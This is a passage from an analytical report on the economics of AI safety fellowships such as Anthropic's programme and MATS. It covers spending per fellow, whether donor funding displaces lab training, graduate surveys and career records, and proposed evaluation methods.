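So most fellows don't join Anthropic, at least not straight away. The company says it has helped many of them into safety jobs at other organisations, but it doesn't say how many went to rival labs. Nearly everything fellows learn is useful to other employers, since they work on public tools and publish their results. Anthropic is therefore paying for general training, which no employer in Becker's market would do, and mostly for people it doesn't then employ.

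### Spending per fellow

The table compares Anthropic's terms with those of MATS. The last two columns include only stipends and research or computing budgets.

| Programme and start | Length | Weekly stipend | Monthly budget | Total per fellow | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 6 months | $2,100 | About $10,000 | $115,000 | $4,400 |
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 | About $15,000 | $125,000 | $7,400 |
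| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $1,250 | $4,000 | $27,000 | $2,250 |
| MATS, January 2027 | 12 weeks | $1,600 | Up to $16,000 | Up to $67,000 | Up to $5,600 |

In mid-2026 Anthropic's stipend was about three times the MATS stipend. The real difference was smaller because MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. When planning its 2026 expansion, MATS estimated the full cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. Anthropic was spending about three times that per fellow, before counting benefits, office space or its researchers' time.

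Anthropic's total spending is harder to work out, because the terms changed and some fellows may not have used their whole budget. Four months of stipends and research budgets for all 200 fellows would have cost about $15 million on the original weekly terms and about $25 million on the mid-2026 terms. Anthropic probably spent an amount in that range over nearly two years, which is comparable to the $20.9 million in cash that MATS received in 2025 alone. Its actual cost may be lower, because part of the computing budget may go on Anthropic's own models, which cost the company less than the listed price.

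Fellows no longer seem to give up much salary for this training. The engineer earning $150,000 in the earlier example would have lost about $20,000 by joining Anthropic's first cohort for six months. By mid-2026, the same engineer would have gained about $16,000 over four months. A full year at $3,850 a week would come to about $200,000, so only people who could earn more than that elsewhere were taking a pay cut.

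### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI announced its newer Safety Fellowship in April 2026 as a pilot running from 14 September to 5 February, about 21 weeks. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI staff, though the announcement gives no amounts. They can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, the non-profit that hosts the Astra Fellowship. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models).

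OpenAI's training, like Anthropic's, is almost entirely general. Fellows get credits for OpenAI's public API but no access to its internal systems, so they can't learn much that only OpenAI could use. The first cohort hasn't finished, so there is no hiring rate yet.

Google DeepMind does not appear to run a comparable safety fellowship, but its researchers mentor at MATS, which gives the company some of the same contact with promising newcomers while donors pay the stipends.

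### Staff time and cash for outside programmes

MATS's *Anthropic* page lists eleven Anthropic researchers as a single group of mentors. If each supervised two fellows for the minimum of one hour per fellow per week, their time over twelve weeks would come to 264 hours, worth $132,000 at the $500 an hour used earlier. At four hours per fellow per week, it would be worth $528,000. Donors would pay $594,000 for the same 22 fellows' stipends and computing budgets on the summer 2026 terms, so a lab whose staff gave four hours could contribute almost as much as the donors.

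These sums assume that mentoring replaces other work. If researchers mentor in the evening, they give up their own time instead of their employer's. Mentors also benefit. MATS told donors on the funding platform Manifund that its fellows are often good research assistants and future hires for mentors. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the benefits mentors mentioned most often were helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety and advancing their own projects. The median mentor also thought that MATS's research managers had saved them four productive hours.

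MATS finds the applicants, houses them and helps manage their projects, which makes mentoring much less work. Donations may therefore lead lab staff to spend more time mentoring. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, commented on the Manifund page that MATS had let him mentor many more people than he would have managed alone.

If MATS closed, some of this mentoring would probably stop, but the rest could continue elsewhere. Nine of the eleven Anthropic researchers who mentor at MATS are also listed as potential mentors for Anthropic's own 2026 fellowship. They could spend the same hours mentoring there, and Anthropic would pay the stipends.

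Cash from the labs is much harder to find. MATS lists the credits and product access from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as non-cash donations, along with research grants of unstated value from the AI company Thinking Machines in November 2025. MATS has not yet published its cash donations for 2026, so a lab may have given some since.

Labs probably pay at least one outside organisation, the non-profit Constellation, for services. Constellation manages applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship, runs the Berkeley workspace the fellows use, and provides workspace for OpenAI's fellows. It is unlikely to do this work for two rich companies for free. But any such payments would be for help with the labs' own programmes rather than support for other organisations' programmes.

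The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a more likely source of large donations. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers and funders, estimates that the foundation's giving related to AI safety will rise from nothing in 2025 to about $250 million in 2026. Its priorities in this area are biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Some of that money could reach training programmes, but it would come from a shareholder, not from the lab's own budget.

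### What labs gain from fellows who leave

Labs might pay for general training to help them choose whom to hire, to get useful research from fellows, to improve their reputation, or to help the field grow. These motives overlap, but each would lead to somewhat different spending.

If a lab mainly wanted to screen recruits, it would prefer fellows who would accept a job there. Anthropic's requirements have moved in that direction. For the first cohort, it looked for people who wanted to continue in safety research. In its listing for the May and July 2026 cohorts, it also looked for people interested in a full-time role at Anthropic. The lab would learn which fellows were good by working with them for four months, as temporary-help agencies learned which workers were good through free courses.

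The fellowship is an expensive way to recruit, however. If Anthropic spends $125,000 on each fellow and hires 35% of them, it pays about $357,000 per hire, before counting mentors' time. Some of those people would have joined anyway, so each additional hire costs more than that. Anthropic could also observe MATS fellows through its mentors there, at much lower cost. A lab might still think the money is well spent if a poor hire is costly or good candidates are very scarce, but screening would be easier to justify if the fellows who didn't join had also produced something useful.

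Over 80% of the fellows in Anthropic's first cohort produced papers, and over 65% of all its fellows have published work from the fellowship, although the most recent ones have had less time to publish. Mentors propose the projects, so fellows work on questions that Anthropic wants answered, and Anthropic sees the results before rivals can read the papers. One fellow developed a method that needs only a few examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic describes this work as a key component of its safeguards for releasing models at its third safety level. Other fellows built agents that found $4.6 million worth of weaknesses in blockchain contracts.

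If the research is valuable enough, Anthropic's spending is consistent with Becker's theory after all. Under the theory, an employer can pay for work that also teaches the worker something. If a fellow costs $125,000 and produces $200,000 worth of research in four months, the research covers the cost of any training, even on a good stipend. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether this happens, because the company doesn't publish what the research is worth. If fellows' research is worth more than they cost, the number of places Anthropic funds probably depends more on its supply of good projects and available mentors than on how many people donors train.

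The value of a good reputation is harder to measure. Papers by fellows carry the lab's name, and a well-paid safety programme may impress job applicants and regulators. But a lab that mainly wanted publicity could probably get much of it from a dozen fellows, without taking 200 or raising the stipend by 83%. A higher stipend makes more sense as a way to attract people with other good offers. This argument doesn't extend to OpenAI's fellowship, because the programme is too new and its scale too uncertain.

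When Anthropic announced its fellowship on its Alignment Science Blog, it argued that AI safety needed a broader pool of researchers and that working with newcomers had sped up progress on its own priorities. A lab that wanted only to increase the number of safety researchers, wherever they ended up, could have funded three extra MATS fellows for what it spent on one of its own, but no lab had given MATS cash by the end of 2025.

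This is fairly good evidence that concern for the field is not the main motive. However, Coefficient Giving already pays for most of MATS, so a gift from a lab might only have saved Coefficient Giving money. In that case, a lab that cared about the field would do better to run a programme donors weren't funding and to contribute its researchers' time, which donors can't easily buy.

Screening and research seem to explain the spending best. A lab gets both when fellows work with its own staff on questions it has chosen. That would explain why Anthropic spends $125,000 on a fellow in its own programme and gives MATS only credits and mentors. This explanation also suggests that a lab would replace only some of the training places donors now fund. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for its fellows and requires them to have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, while MATS provides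 American visas for foreign fellows. MATS also trains people in theoretical research and in founding new organisations, which Anthropic's tracks don't cover.

Donor-funded training places can also make later lab training possible. Donors funded Nina Panickssery's MATS fellowship in 2023, and Panickssery was later among the potential mentors for Anthropic's first cohort. An estimate of deadweight based only on Panickssery's own career would leave out anyone Panickssery later trained.

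### Labs and donors expanded at the same time

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures together gave MATS about $4 million in 2024 and $20 million in 2025. In those two years, Anthropic went from a handful of informal collaborations to regular cohorts of fellows. It raised the fellows' stipend between the autumn of 2025 and January 2026, when applications closed for the May and July cohorts. OpenAI announced its fellowship in April 2026, shortly before MATS ran its largest cohort and began offering three cohorts a year. In August 2026, MATS added its residency for established researchers.

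Donors' budgets for AI safety as a whole have also grown. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving's budget will rise from about $400 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2026, and that the budget of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, will rise from $60 million to $350 million. These figures are rough, and only part of the money goes to training.

Donors have not driven labs out of training altogether, since Anthropic started a programme just as donors were giving MATS five times as much. But labs might have trained more people if donors had trained fewer. Suppose a lab wants the field to gain 300 trained researchers one year and 600 the next. Donors train 250 and then 450, and the lab trains the rest, 50 and then 150. The lab's programme triples while donors are expanding, even though every place that donors fund replaces one that the lab would have funded.

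The opposite explanation fits the same facts. Donors may have paid for people whom no lab would have trained, while labs expanded for their own reasons. Rapid progress in AI gave both groups more reason to train safety researchers, and the labs had more money to do so. When one cause raises both kinds of spending, their rising together is very weak evidence of how either affects the other.

Donors and labs may also be reacting to each other. MATS raised its weekly stipend from $1,250 to $1,600 after Anthropic had raised its own from $2,100 to $3,850. The programmes want many of the same people, so MATS may have needed to pay more to keep attracting them. In that case, some of the new donations went to higher pay rather than extra places, as Goolsbee found with public research spending. MATS's cost per additional fellow has risen from $24,400 for summer 2024 to the $40,800 it estimated for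 2026, though higher stipends are only one possible reason.

A sudden cut in donations would be more informative, provided it was unrelated to the labs' own need for researchers. For example, a foundation might lose money on its investments and halve its training grants for a year. The number of extra fellows the labs then took on would roughly measure deadweight.

Until something like that happens, Anthropic's newer tracks offer a weaker test. Anthropic is paying to train outsiders to make machine-learning systems run faster, which philanthropists who want to reduce catastrophic risks have little reason to fund. This is what one would expect if labs were willing to fund general training wherever donors didn't. But a lab can probably earn more from someone who makes its models cheaper to run than from someone who studies their risks, so it might be less willing to replace donors' spending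 on safety.

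## What graduate surveys and career records show

MATS and its main funder have asked people directly what they would have done without a donor-funded place, which a lab's budget can't show for any particular fellow. One researcher has also traced graduates' careers through their public profiles.

### MATS's 2024 survey

In the first half of 2024, MATS asked graduates of its first four cohorts (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023) what they had done since, and 72 of them (46%) replied. MATS was much smaller then, so the answers are now mostly of historical interest.

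Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, the branches of safety research that try to give AI systems the right goals and to limit the damage if that fails. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities, or making models more powerful. Two more graduates later told MATS that they were too. Of the three, two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and the third worked on safety-related start-ups at an incubator.

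About 85 graduates didn't reply. The true share of all graduates working in alignment was 36% if none of those 85 did, and 90% if all of them did. People whose careers in the field have gone well are probably more willing to answer a survey from the programme that trained them, so the true share was probably below the 78% found among those who replied.

The 29% who worked independently are also hard to interpret. They usually live on grants or savings, so no employer has yet decided that their skills are worth a salary. If donors fund both the fellowship and a later research grant, each such researcher costs them far more than the fellowship place alone.

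Among respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. When MATS asked how the programme had helped with these applications, 49% credited better research or technical skills, 38% credited credentials that employers could recognise, and 8% thought MATS had made no difference. Credentials help graduates get hired without making them more productive, so donors were partly paying for screening.

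MATS's strongest evidence of its own effect concerned publications. Since starting the programme, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on the discussion site LessWrong. MATS reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but it doesn't separate the two answers, which mean very different things. Even a definite answer would show only that the programme led to a particular publication. A doctoral student who spent the same summer in a university laboratory might have written a different paper and entered the field at the same time.

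One respondent gave a clearer example of a changed career. This person would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, but wasn't sure the change was for the better.

### Fellows who would have come unpaid

In the same survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. MATS paid $4,800 a month in summer 2023.

This is the most direct evidence on deadweight in an AI safety fellowship, but it applies only to the stipend. An unpaid fellow would still have needed a mentor, an office and somewhere to live, all of which MATS arranged. If the same share held in summer 2026, 36 of the 120 fellows would have come unpaid, and their stipends made up $540,000 of the $1.8 million total. MATS could have saved that money only by knowing who they were, and applicants would have had little reason to say they would come unpaid if saying so lost them $15,000.

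The 30% figure may be too high. Graduates answered after the programme, knowing how it had turned out, and the most enthusiastic were probably the most likely to reply. Applicants also have better-paid options now. MATS offered $5,000 a month for autumn 2026, hardly more than in 2023, while Anthropic's mid-2026 fellowship paid the equivalent of about $16,700 a month. Someone who would have worked at MATS unpaid in 2023 might now go to Anthropic instead.

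An evaluation specialist who examined MATS's figures in 2026 argued from the 30% that people keen enough to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered alignment research without it. MATS may therefore be good at choosing people who would have succeeded anyway, and may be taking credit for their success.

Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, had given a reason to doubt this in an earlier comment. He thought that without a programme like MATS, a junior researcher would realistically have to apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope for a mentor. He also said that many of the applicants MATS turned away were very capable and couldn't find anything better. If he was right, the keenest fellows would have been willing to pay for training, as Becker expected, but might have found nobody to provide it. Kidd has an interest in the answer, and records of what the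 rejected applicants went on to do would be better evidence than either argument.

### MATS's later figures

In December 2024, MATS reported on fellows from one of that year's cohorts who had stayed for an extension. Within five months of leaving, 61% were working full time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. Only 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations. A third were independent researchers, 22% were doing doctorates and 17% had not found work.

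For its 2026 recruitment, MATS advertised that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. It reported 446 fellows since the programme began. In another notice that season, MATS gave the same percentages but applied them only to people who had graduated before 2025.

In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd used the larger group and said that 80% of the 446 had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, though some of them were independent researchers living on grants. About 98% were employed in some capacity. The narrower version is more plausible, since many 2025 fellows were probably still on extensions of six to twelve months.

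The results of a more recent MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, are hard to use. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS data, the 123 replies came mainly from engaged and successful alumni. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Credentials and contacts together came up more than twice as often as skills. If these answers are typical, many fellows gained as much from being visible to employers as from what they learned. A lab could provide that kind of help cheaply by interviewing more people.

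### The share who work at frontier labs

The same analysis has a column headed "frontier lab", with values between 50% and 100% for each cohort. Read literally, the column means that about four-fifths of respondents worked at a frontier lab. But the analysis doesn't define the term, and a neighbouring column shows about 95% of the same people at AI safety organisations. Some lab employees might count under both headings, but such a large overlap is hard to believe because many MATS graduates work at non-profits, universities and government institutes. The column may record something else, such as where people had applied or hoped to work.

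There seems to be no reliable published figure for the share of fellowship graduates who work at frontier labs. The closest estimate comes from a dataset of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, which one researcher assembled largely by hand from public profiles. MATS accounts for 218 of them, GovAI for 118, ERA for 84 and Pivotal for 67. The researcher estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows, or roughly 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. This excludes the safety team members, whom a donor would most want to count. The researcher worked quickly, used AI tools to extract some of the data, and had no formal definition of AI safety work.

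MATS graduates may go into capabilities work more often than the 2024 survey suggested. In a comment under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone who calls MATS graduates "our alumni" puts the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs at eight to one. If 80% of graduates work in safety, about 10% would work in capabilities, compared with 1.4% in the survey. This could be partly because career records include people who didn't answer the survey, and graduates who had joined a pretraining team might well have preferred not to.

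The missing figure would help to set an upper limit on one kind of deadweight, the training that labs would have paid for anyway. A lab has little reason to train people it doesn't expect to hire, so if labs employed 30% of a programme's graduates, they would probably not have paid to train many more than 30%. The limit would be loose, because Anthropic pays to train all its fellows but hires only a little over a third of them. It also wouldn't cover fellows who would have paid for their own training.

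Graduates who do get jobs at a lab could easily pay for their training afterward. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that a junior software engineer at a frontier lab might earn around $350,000 and that labs paid safety staff as well as anyone else. At that salary, an engineer would earn the equivalent of MATS's entire summer 2026 stipend in just over two weeks, before tax.

About 12% of the people in the 647-profile dataset had done another AI safety fellowship before the one for which they were included, and 11% did another afterwards. At ERA, 20% went on to a further fellowship, compared with 7% at MATS. When someone did more than one fellowship, donors paid for each round of training, and each programme could count the same eventual job as its own success.

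### What a funder's survey found

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In the second survey, 329 people listed, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the funder's capacity-building team supported.

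Few survey respondents named a research fellowship as an influence. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (20%) and the Effective Altruism Global conferences (12%). Only six people, or 2%, named MATS, then known as SERI MATS. The survey mainly reflects influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was still small and new, so it is weak evidence of the programme's effect today. But the results are consistent with many people deciding to work on AI safety before they apply for a fellowship, though a fellowship can still determine whether they succeed.

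The funder ran the survey itself and found some respondents through the organisations it paid, which may have led them to name those organisations. Respondents might also have entered the field without the influences they called important. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, received a career grant from the funder and took part in GovAI's fellowship. Hazell would probably have reached AI governance anyway, but credits the grant and fellowship with making it happen much faster.

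Money seems to have mattered more to Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research after taking part in MATS. Before MATS, Hobbhahn worried whether leaving a stable career was financially responsible, and a personal research grant largely resolved this worry. His account is consistent with the idea that a lack of savings keeps capable people out of the field. However, the funder's staff member who chose these accounts says they are not representative.

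### Seventeen programmes without a comparison group

The evaluation specialist who questioned MATS's figures had little experience of AI safety and no stake in the programmes. In 2026 the specialist audited 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, SPAR and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't take part. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on what participants said.

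Only two programmes published the response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one published the full cost of each outcome. None announced before a cohort began what it would measure. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses and has raised $35 million, reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role or say how many people it asked.

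AI Safety Camp spends between $60,000 and $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. It was the only programme to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The assessors warned that people who seemed to enter the field through the camp might have done so anyway, because they were already interested.

Kidd replied that AI Safety Camp had commissioned the study because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to commission one. Coefficient Giving had also investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. A funder can make good decisions with private evidence, but other donors, applicants and rival programmes can't check it. ML4Good, which runs training camps and wasn't in the audit, published its own assessment soon afterwards, with a response rate and a cost per outcome. The assessment also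 lacked a comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to add one for its next cohort.

### Whether the person and the post were both additional

The specialist proposed that a graduate's job adds a researcher to the field only if the graduate would not have got it without the programme and the employer would not have filled the post with someone equally good. The first condition excludes deadweight, and the second excludes displacement.

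A placement rate does not measure how many researchers a programme added to the field. If 80 out of 100 fellows get jobs in the field, the programme could have added 80 researchers or none, because the fellows might have found such jobs without it.

None of the 17 programmes had published anything on the second part. Participants can't answer it, because they rarely know who else applied. A hiring manager could, if asked at the time who else was on the shortlist and what the organisation would have done without the person it chose. Among the organisations the specialist looked at, 80,000 Hours has come closest, reporting 15 placements in which the employer hired someone it was not otherwise considering.

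Displacement could become more common as programmes grow. Kidd cited an estimate that the AI safety field grows by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40 to 70%. If the quality of applicants doesn't fall, each employer has more good people to choose from every year, and its second choice is closer in quality to its first.

### Comparing fellows with applicants who just missed out

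For the first part of the test, the specialist proposed a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. Economists have used it to study early-career research grants and start-up accelerators. If a programme admits everyone who scores at least *c*, the effect of admission at the cutoff is

*effect* = *Y*(just above *c*) − *Y*(just below *c*)

where *Y* is the share of people who are working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Two applicants whose scores differ by a point are probably about equally able, so a sudden jump in *Y* at the cutoff is likely to come from the programme.

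The study could use old applications. Programmes already hold the scores, and a researcher could find most people's jobs and publications online without a survey. The main difficulty would be handling the data legally, since applicants supplied it for a selection decision. The specialist also recommended announcing the analysis in advance, so that a programme couldn't run the comparison privately and publish it only if the result was flattering, and having someone record the outcomes without knowing who had been admitted.

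Some evidence suggests that people near the cutoff are similar. An unsigned review of fellow selection at MATS (2026) found that application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three successive cohorts. Mentors rated only the people they had admitted, which makes applications look less informative than they are. But a gap of one or two places in the ranking is probably a very weak predictor of who will be the better researcher.

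The largest problem is the small number of applicants. In summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. If 60% of those 63 end up in the field, a simple comparison of the two groups would be likely to detect only effects of about 20 percentage points or more. A discontinuity design would need even more people, because applicants far from the cutoff contribute little to the estimate. Combining ten sets of applicants of that size would reduce the detectable effect to about 7 points, but would average together programmes that may work very differently.

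MATS also has no single cutoff. Mentors choose their own fellows, so an applicant might narrowly miss a place with one mentor and have no chance with another. In 2026, MATS did use a numerical score to decide which applicants mentors would see. But applicants who barely passed that stage almost never received an offer, so comparing them with those who barely failed would reveal almost nothing about the fellowship.

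Applicants who narrowly miss a place at MATS may get similar training at LASR Labs or Pivotal, or reapply to MATS, which has three intakes a year. If 30% of them get into MATS later, a 10-point gap between them and the applicants first accepted corresponds to an effect of about 14 points. If they join a different fellowship, the comparison measures how much better MATS is than the next programme on the applicant's list. That helps a donor choose between fellowships, but it could make fellowships as a whole look less effective than they are.

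Even a large and careful study would measure the effect of MATS only on applicants near the admissions cutoff. A donor needs that figure to decide whether to pay for 130 places instead of 120, but to decide whether MATS should exist, the donor also needs to know what it does for its strongest fellows, who never come close to rejection.

### Speed and exceptional graduates

Kidd objected that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. It deliberately picks the strongest applicants, even if some would have entered the field anyway. Kidd also argued that people with a better option, such as a full-time offer from a safety organisation, would presumably take it instead of joining MATS.

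This second argument shows that fellows preferred MATS to their other options at the time, but not how long they would otherwise have waited for a job. In the 2024 survey, only 10% of graduates said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. But publication dates are a poor guide to when careers start, and fellows whose papers would never have existed without MATS might not have chosen either answer.

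If a fellowship brings someone's career forward by six months, it may still be good value. At MATS's estimate of $40,800 for each additional fellow in 2026, a donor would pay about $82,000 for each extra year of work, before allowing for displacement or the researcher's salary. The near-miss comparison could test whether fellowships speed up careers by measuring how long each group took to find a first job in the field.

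Some of the specialist's critics suggested going further and choosing at random among the best applicants, which would give more convincing results. Kidd was reluctant because MATS's mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and Kidd thinks AI may match human abilities within a few years. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of old applications, which wouldn't change any mentor's choice.

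Another objection is that most of the benefit may come from a few exceptional graduates. Someone involved in selection at ML4Good thought that the best three people in a cohort of 15 often achieved more than the other 12 combined. A study of applicants around the cutoff would miss those top graduates. The specialist replied that outstanding people are the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the biggest difference to people near the cutoff.

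A programme's value could come mainly from its few exceptional participants or from its many ordinary ones, because a small change in an exceptional career can outweigh a large change in an ordinary one. In a hypothetical cohort of 100, five people each do work worth 20 units and the other 95 each do work worth one. If the programme is responsible for 30% of what the 95 achieve, it adds about 28 units there. It adds another 10 if it is responsible for 10% of what the top five achieve, and 50 if it is responsible for half. The value of the whole cohort then depends heavily on five people, too few for any statistical comparison.

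Founders are the most likely examples. They also create jobs instead of filling them, so displacement is less of a concern, although a new organisation still competes for donors and staff. Hobbhahn says Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. The founder of Timaeus, another research organisation started by MATS graduates, made a more modest claim in the 2024 survey, estimating that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later.

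## What hiring managers, funders and critics say

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from labs, think tanks, safety charities, companies and government bodies. He asked them who they needed and why they struggled to hire. The findings help explain why a field that trains over 2,000 people a year still reports a shortage of talent. They don't cover individual vacancies, so they can't be used to estimate a rate of displacement.

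### A shortage of mentors

Most technical organisations lacked senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls, however much money the organisation has. Many employers therefore hire only people who need very little supervision. Kidd described the same problem to The Cognitive Revolution, reporting that managers say they have the money and the need to hire, but that candidates don't meet their standard. According to Kidd, Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, and one of its managers may have been responsible for 18 people.

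Managers trusted a candidate most if they or a colleague they respected had worked with that person. This counted for more than interviews, credentials or even publications. Fellowships therefore serve as long job trials. Some managers wanted longer ones, because three months often isn't enough to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Those managers seem to want information about candidates more than they want candidates trained. At the summer 2026 MATS stipend, four weeks would cost $5,000 a person before housing and computing, which a lab could easily pay.

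Employers also asked for standard written evaluations from mentors, because they learn little from ordinary academic references. These evaluations would help fellows and small employers, but they would also give every lab information about a fellow that only the mentor's lab has now. If Acemoglu and Pischke are right, employers pay for general training partly because they have this private information, so sharing it could make labs a little less willing to provide mentors.

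Labs have separate staff for safety research and for building safety measures into their products. Engineers who build these measures have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, which nobody can learn to do outside a lab. Labs mostly fill these posts with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. This is what Becker would expect of firm-specific training, and donors pay for none of it. However, the interviews also led MATS to suggest giving fellows practice on large shared codebases like those at labs. That skill is general and labs want it badly, so this part of the training might have more deadweight than most for fellows who go on to labs.

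MATS chose the interviewees and reports impressions instead of counts. It also stands to benefit from the finding that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs. Its finding that mentors are scarce is more believable, because it is awkward for an organisation that depends on mentors' time.

### Unfilled posts with hundreds of applicants

In April 2026, someone who had reviewed about three years of published material on AI safety hiring also concluded that the field had plenty of young researchers and too few senior ones. Research managers seemed particularly hard to find. The review relied heavily on MATS and Coefficient Giving, so it is only partly independent of the 23 interviews.

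The shortage looks worse outside research. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* reports that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants. Jobs such as programme manager or chief of staff often attract hundreds of applicants, but at most five meet the basic requirements. About seven fellowships prepared people for non-research work in 2026 and expected to train around 300. These figures are partly anecdotal, and the article also announces a new residency for non-research work at Constellation and the training organisation Kairos.

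A separate set of interviews covered 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who hire for it or match candidates to jobs. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Even so, some posts stayed empty for months, and some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

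Employers disagreed about how good the applicants were. One regularly found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance, while another found that people with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials. Displacement is probably close to total at the first employer and much lower at the second, a difference that can't be inferred from the number of applicants alone.

*AI safety is maturing*, an earlier article from the same series of interviews, points to a cheaper source of senior staff, experienced professionals from other industries. Several participants thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. If they are right, other industries have already paid for most of the training, and AI safety organisations could benefit by hiring the people they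 trained, as the next employer does in the poaching externality. A donor might then get more for the same money from a short course for experienced managers than from a long fellowship for graduates. But this would work only if employers were willing to hire those managers, and many of the 18 professionals had found it hard to get into the field.

### Training when mentors are the limit

A shortage of mentors limits what a training grant can achieve. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers who can each supervise four juniors, and all 400 junior posts are full. Training another 100 juniors to the same standard adds no posts. The newcomers either take jobs that others would have had or find no work in the field.

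Better training could still help. If juniors needed a fifth less supervision, each senior could take on five, and the field would have room for 500 juniors. If instead ten juniors became able to supervise others, there would be 110 seniors and 440 juniors, 50 more people in total. In this example, donors achieve more by helping researchers become independent or become mentors than by funding more beginners. MATS's extensions and its residency for established researchers are closer to that aim than its twelve-week programme.

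The example leaves out the fact that juniors become seniors over time, so a field that stopped training beginners would eventually run short of mentors. It also treats all juniors as equally good. A larger pool lets employers choose better people, though the gain shrinks with each extra applicant.

AI makes the shortage of seniors worse. The organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They reported that experienced engineers notice badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and build on it until someone has to rewrite it. Most of the technical organisations also expected people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. A MATS staff member who discussed these forecasts said nobody had formally checked how accurate the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had been.

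A commenter under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that half of the people who started in AI safety over the following year would never catch up with AI's research ability. Other commenters answered that much of the field's value doesn't come from research, and that some people, even students, do useful work within a year. The first commenter agreed that the argument applied much less to policy and communications.

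Employers have to train most of the senior people the field lacks, because experience comes mainly from years in a job. Non-profits are badly placed to pay for this. Kidd put the pay of research scientists at FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, at roughly $100,000 to $170,000, about half or less of what a junior engineer might earn at a frontier lab. A non-profit that spends three years turning a graduate into a mentor may therefore lose that person to a lab. The theory of the poaching externality supports funding those three years more clearly than it supports funding summer training for another beginner.

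### Why funders pay

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which supports researchers at non-profits and universities, argues in *The case for independent AI safety funding* that labs fund established researchers but "don't focus on educating and upskilling newcomers". This is one of several reasons it gives for funding that is independent of the labs. The article was probably written before Anthropic had its first fellows, because it describes a $10 million industry research fund as recent.

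The claim is now at best half right, because Anthropic started its own fellowship mainly for people new to safety. But those people already had strong technical skills, and Kidd put the acceptance rate at about 2%. Labs seem to do much less for people who still need an introductory course or a bootcamp, so the argument about newcomers supports grants for the earliest stages of training better than grants for selective fellowships.

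Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, argues that persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life nearly doubles one's lifetime contribution, which is more than one would add by spending the same time on the work directly. Bergal joined the team full time after concluding that it achieved several times as much as the technical grantmaking team did at that time, but thinks the technical opportunities have improved since 2021.

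The multiplier depends on additionality. Suppose a researcher gives up six months of work to recruit a friend, who then works in the field for five years. If the friend would never have joined otherwise, the field gains ten times the work it gave up. If there is an 80% chance that the friend would have joined anyway, the expected gain is only one year of work. If there is also an even chance that the friend displaces an equally good candidate, the expected gain falls to six months, which only replaces the time the researcher gave up. A shortage of mentors lowers the multiplier by making displacement more likely.

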